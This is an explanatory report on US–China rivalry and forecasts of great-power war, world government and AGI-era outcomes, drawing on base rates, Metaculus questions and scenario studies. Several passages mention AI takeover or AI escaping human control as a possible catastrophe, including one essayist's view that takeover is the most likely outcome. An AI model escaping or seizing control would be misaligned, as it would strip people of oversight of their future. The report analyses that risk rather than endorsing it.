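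The record doesn't look much like preparation for war either. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders negotiated over tariffs and soybeans and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected to fight soon. They also planned to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. For now, the United States and China are best described as two sovereign states that compete hard and try to keep the competition under control.

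The American and Chinese governments both say they want "strategic stability", which nuclear planners use to mean a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first, but they don't necessarily agree on what that involves. After the May summit, Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the term. Washington was promoting deals, while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. In November, Xi also linked good relations to American conduct over Taiwan, which no AI dialogue will resolve.

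During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders also held summits and arms talks for much of the quarter century after they set up their hotline. Over the same period, the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew roughly tenfold, the two countries armed opposing sides in several wars, and Petrov's false alarm occurred. The talks may have helped prevent a nuclear war, but they did not mean that the danger had passed.

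The present arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem as long as they were both in charge, but Trump has about two years left in office. A channel run by permanent staff could outlast his presidency, but only if both governments choose to use it. In February 2023, for example, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined.

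## How probable is each outcome, by the forecasts made so far?

Forecasters have estimated the probability of some of the outcomes, mostly war. They usually start with how often great powers have fought, then adjust for what has changed.

### From a yearly rate to a longer risk

Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past five centuries, which works out to about a 2% chance of such a war in any year. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* presents the count, made by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller.

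If the yearly risk of war is p, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% a year, the chance of 25 years without a war is 0.99^25, or 78%, so the chance of war is 22%.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | Over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 53% |
| 2% | 18% | 40% | 78% |

If the chance of a great-power war were 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one from 1945 to 2026 would have been about 19%. The long peace could therefore be luck. It would also be shorter, starting only in 1953, if China already counted as a great power when its soldiers fought American ones in the Korean War.

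### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined because modern states, trade and a more cosmopolitan outlook favour empathy and reason over conquest and revenge. According to the Mershon Center, Braumoeller replied in *Only the Dead* (2019) that he had looked at every way of measuring a decline and found no long-term evidence of one.

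Braumoeller used the Correlates of War dataset, which starts in 1816 and counts a conflict between states as a war once about 1,000 people have died in battle. He also counted smaller clashes in which both sides used force. The world has far more states than it used to, so clashes could become more common even if each pair of states fought no more often. He therefore divided the number of clashes by the number of pairs of states that might plausibly fight, such as neighbours. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since the early 19th century except the world wars. The rate fell around 2000, but only to roughly its level in the late 19th century.

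The dataset has a serious gap in its early years. It includes only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, because until 1920 a state needed diplomatic missions with both Britain and France to be counted. A dataset with looser rules lists 135. Europe was unusually peaceful after Napoleon's defeat, so comparing Europe then with the whole world now could hide a real decline in war.

Very large wars are also too rare to show a clear trend. *Great power conflict*, an article by the researcher Stephen Clare for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, examines 95 wars between states. The median war killed 8,000 people in battle, but the average was 334,000. The Second World War caused almost 17 million of these deaths, more than all the other wars combined.

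Braumoeller estimated that if states keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that a war in the next 100 years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle, which is now more than 80 million people. Under his model, each war also has at least a one-in-3,300 chance of killing everyone, which adds up to 1.5% over 50 wars. Clare thinks this extinction estimate is too high, because it extrapolates to a war more than 100 times larger than any in the data, and because leaders would have strong reasons to stop fighting before then.

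Clare takes both sides of the dispute seriously. In an earlier calculation, he compared the possibility that the yearly risk of great-power war is still 2% with the possibility that it fell to 0.4% after 1945. Before taking the long peace into account, he gave the higher risk a 65% chance of being right. Seventy-seven years of peace would have a 21% chance at the higher risk and a 73% chance at the lower one, so the probability that the higher risk is right falls to

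(0.65 × 0.21) / (0.65 × 0.21 + 0.35 × 0.73) ≈ 35%.

Weighting the two risks accordingly gives a 45% chance of a great-power war before 2100. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed drop in risk. If the risk fell to 0.1% instead of 0.4%, the same method gives 29%. On Clare's question, five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance at 23.5%.

Clare's method implies a chance of about 22% before 2050, but he estimates about one in three after also considering present tensions, other forecasts and the possible effects of AI.

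### Why AI could change the rate

Applying a base rate assumes that the future will resemble the past. Nuclear weapons may already have made that assumption false. AI could lower the risk of war further by helping governments check on one another, or raise it by giving them a reason to attack before a rival pulls ahead.

A short dangerous period could matter more than decades of ordinary risk. If the yearly risk is normally 0.4% but rises to 5% for five years while AGI upsets the balance of power, the chance of war over 25 years rises from 10% to 29%. Past wars give little evidence about whether 5% is the right figure, because no country has ever had AGI.

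### What forecasters on Metaculus expect

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. In September 2026, the combined forecast of about 3,300 people on its question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* was a 22% chance. It was 20% in March 2023 and 25% in June 2026.

The answer is yes only if at least 10 million people die and the countries involved have more than 30% of world output or more than half the world's people. According to the rules that the website Mantic reproduces, a country is involved if combat directly kills at least 1,000 of its people, or if its forces directly kill that many. A US–China war confined to the area around Taiwan would therefore qualify if it killed 10 million people, but a global war that killed two million would not.

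The forecast of 22% is equivalent to about 1.1% a year. In Braumoeller's model, each war has about a 1% chance of killing 10 million people in battle, so 12 wars before 2050 would mean roughly an 11% chance of one that large. Metaculus's figure is higher partly because it also counts civilian deaths.

A looser definition makes war look much more likely. In March 2023, the median forecast date for the next war between any two of the ten largest military spenders was 2048. Either a formal declaration of war or news reports describing the two countries as at war would have counted.

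The table gives forecasts on narrower questions. The US–China figure is more than three years old and predates the recent agreements between the two governments.

| Question | Forecast | Date and number of forecasters | Assumes AGI arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the United States and China fight a war before 2035? | 17% | June 2023, number not reported | No |
| Will the United States and Russia fight a war before 2050? | 10% | October 2025, 406 | No |
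| Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III? | 8% | November 2025, about 60 | Yes |
| Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power? | 6% | November 2025, 59 | Yes |
| Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100? | 6% | December 2024, 145 | No |

Clare, who reports the US–China forecast, also found a 20% forecast in June 2023 for a US–Russia war with at least 1,000 battle deaths before 2050. A later forecast on AlyssaStevens' question *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021) was half that. The two questions may have defined war differently, so the lower figure doesn't prove that forecasters became less worried.

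The forecasts that assume AGI come from Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions. Unless stated otherwise, the questions also assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. By November 2024, 36 forecasters had answered *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* Their median was 10%, and their average was 13.5% because some gave much higher figures. A month later, Metaculus displayed a range of 3–20%. By November 2025, the forecast had fallen to 8% (will_aldred, 2024).

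If that 8% covers only the five years after AGI, it is about 1.7% a year, compared with the 1.1% implied by the general question. The forecasters would then expect AGI to make war somewhat more likely, but still improbable. If they also counted wars before AGI, the yearly figure would be lower. The comparison is weak either way, because about 60 people answered one question and about 3,300 answered the other.

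Forecasters don't seem to expect explosive growth either. In July 2026, 35 people on Metaculus expected world output to be growing by about 7% a year five years after AGI. That is more than twice the recent rate, but far below the 30% considered in studies of explosive growth. At that slower pace, a leader in AI would find it harder to outgrow its rivals.

The 6% forecast for Metaculus' *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* covers both a voluntary world government and an empire. It excludes a treaty that puts only AI under joint control, and a dominant state that gives orders to other governments without replacing them. We can therefore infer little from it about the milder ways states might lose sovereignty.

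### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organization, compares the forecasts of experts with those of "superforecasters", people who have predicted short-term events unusually well. In its 2022 tournament, 169 people estimated the chance of a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. The question did not assume that AGI would arrive.

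| Cause of the catastrophe | Median expert on that risk | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| AI | 12% | 2% |

In a later study, the institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. If the superforecasters are right, the 22% forecast on Metaculus must be either mostly about conventional war or too high.

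Superforecasters' skill at predicting elections or oil prices may not carry over to AI. In 2022 they gave an average chance of about 2% that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9%. AI did reach that standard by 2025. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but this doesn't show that they also underestimated the chance of war.

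Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III?* quotes a survey by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, which found in early 2025 that 40% of respondents expected a world war within ten years. This is the share of people who answered yes, not a 40% probability of war. If those people thought a war was 60% likely and everyone else thought it was 10% likely, the average estimate would be 30%. The survey wasn't conditional on AGI.

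### Where 17%, 25% and 58% come from

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is unusual in dividing the future into outcomes and giving each a probability. In its "unipolar" outcome, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. In the "multipolar" outcome, no nation holds such an advantage through at least the end of this century. In an "existential catastrophe", humanity dies out or loses control of its future, for example because AI takes over.

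The calculation starts with what the leading AI project tries to do. The essay gives a 2/3 chance that it tries for dominance and a 1/3 chance that it aims for a multipolar world. Humanity avoids catastrophe in 1/4 of the bids for dominance and 3/4 of the multipolar attempts. The probabilities are therefore

- one-state dominance: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17%
- several powers: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25%
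- catastrophe: 1 − 1/6 − 1/4 = 7/12, or about 58%.

Failed bids for dominance account for 50 of the 58 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe. The essay gives reasons to think such bids are dangerous, including that a rushed project would cut corners on safety, but it gives no data or calculation to support the figure of 1/4. The table shows how much the results depend on such judgments.

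| Assumption changed | One-state dominance | Several powers | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| Humanity survives 1/2 of bids for dominance | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| The leader tries for dominance only 1/3 of the time | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| Humanity survives 95% of attempts of either kind | 63% | 32% | 5% |

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%, far below the essay's 58% chance of catastrophe. Replacing the essay's figure with 5% and keeping its other assumptions would make one-state dominance by far the most likely outcome.

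The calculation also leaves out some of the essay's scenarios. In one, a state secretly tries for dominance, its rivals find out, and under threat it joins a multinational project, so several powers remain. But the essay's table counts every bid for dominance that avoids catastrophe as a success. If a third of those bids ended in a shared project instead, the probability of one-state dominance would fall to 11% and that of several powers would rise to 31%.

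The essay gives no separate probability for nuclear war because it treats one as a delay: civilization might lose decades or centuries, then face the same choice. That is reasonable if the only question is where history finally settles, but people alive now would hardly consider a nuclear war a delay. The essay also gives no separate probability for states carrying on much as before, because it considers it very unlikely that nobody will ever build superintelligence.

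One commenter objected that the essay seemed to assume AI could give a country a decisive advantage before endangering everyone. The essayist replied that the most likely outcome was AI taking over while countries competed, and agreed that the opening hadn't made this clear.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Other researchers describe possible futures without estimating how likely they are. Özcan and colleagues consulted experts, identified the main uncertainties about AI, and combined possible outcomes for each into five scenarios. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how many organizations control the best systems.

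A single event can change the course of a scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' study. In "The Plateau", progress slows and a leading company gambles on one enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investment collapses but people keep using AI in modest, useful ways. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similarly capable model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. In an overview, the Centre calls a future without disruption unlikely but gives no probability.

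RAND's main scenario study is *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025). The researchers reviewed published work, drafted scenarios, and revised them after 26 interviews. They combined two levels of centralization in AI development with four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or AGI development stops. Only one of the eight resulting scenarios, “Mushroom Cloud Computing”, is a war.

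That doesn't mean war has a one-in-eight chance, because the researchers chose scenarios for their potential impact, whether or not they were likely. They assumed that AGI was possible and would be transformative, and they describe the scenarios as "not meant to be predictions". They also acknowledge that they interviewed mainly AI experts, who may have paid less attention to other influences on world politics. And they gave no separate category to a future in which the United States and China both gain power over the rest of the world.

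*How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) describes four scenarios that differ in who controls AI: American companies, the American government, China, or an international consortium. War isn't one of them, because the study was about a different question.

The African Futures programme at South Africa's Institute for Security Studies covers a wider range of causes. It uses a computer model of population, economies and politics to explore what different global conditions would mean for Africa by 2050. The institute's article *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* discusses the programme's four scenarios, including “World@War”, a series of conflicts that might begin in the Middle East. War helps to produce a dominant state in that scenario, with China's economy 60% larger than America's by 2050, compared with 22% in the programme's usual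 forecast. But the article acknowledges that the scenario doesn't adequately account for AI systems outside human control.

| Study | Outcomes it includes | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Slow progress, dominant companies, great-power rivalry, rapid takeoff | Places scenarios only roughly on its two scales |
| Pavel and colleagues (2025) | American or Chinese dominance, rivalry, weakened states, a treaty, war | Assumes AGI and favours dramatic outcomes |
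| Institute for Security Studies | Sustainable development, division, growth, world war | Doesn't fully account for advanced AI |

The same article argues that near-equality in AI between the United States and China could help them agree on rules, as nuclear parity helped the superpowers agree on arms control. It puts the American lead at about seven months. Its claim that nuclear parity prevented war during the Cuban missile crisis is wrong, because the Soviet Union was still well behind in nuclear weapons in 1962.

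Detailed stories can seem more plausible than they are. RAND's scenario of a successful coalition of democracies requires America to keep its lead, companies to adopt AI quickly, technical leadership to bring political power, allies to cooperate, and developers to keep AGI under control. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of all five being met would be about 33%. A scenario can still be useful if it helps a government notice which condition is failing.

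*Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) examines how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China, but takes no position on whether or when AGI will arrive.

### What nobody has estimated

No published forecast seems to divide the probability among war, one-state dominance, joint control, loss of power from within, AI takeover and continuity, using one end date and one set of definitions. The separate forecasts can't simply be added up because they cover different periods, only some assume AGI, and their outcomes overlap, since a world war could lead to a world government.

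Forecasts are scarcest on national loyalty. Nobody seems to have asked forecasters even a simple question about it, such as whether fewer than half of Americans will tell Gallup they are very or extremely proud of their nationality five years after AGI. Forecasters have also paid little attention to the less obvious ways governments might lose power, such as by becoming dependent on the AI of a company that never becomes a military power.

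Governments would also benefit from forecasts that compare policies, such as the probability of a US–China war if the two countries allow inspections of large data centres and the probability if they don't. They can't get this comparison from a forecast of 22% for world war by 2050, because that figure already includes the forecasters' guesses about which policies governments will choose.
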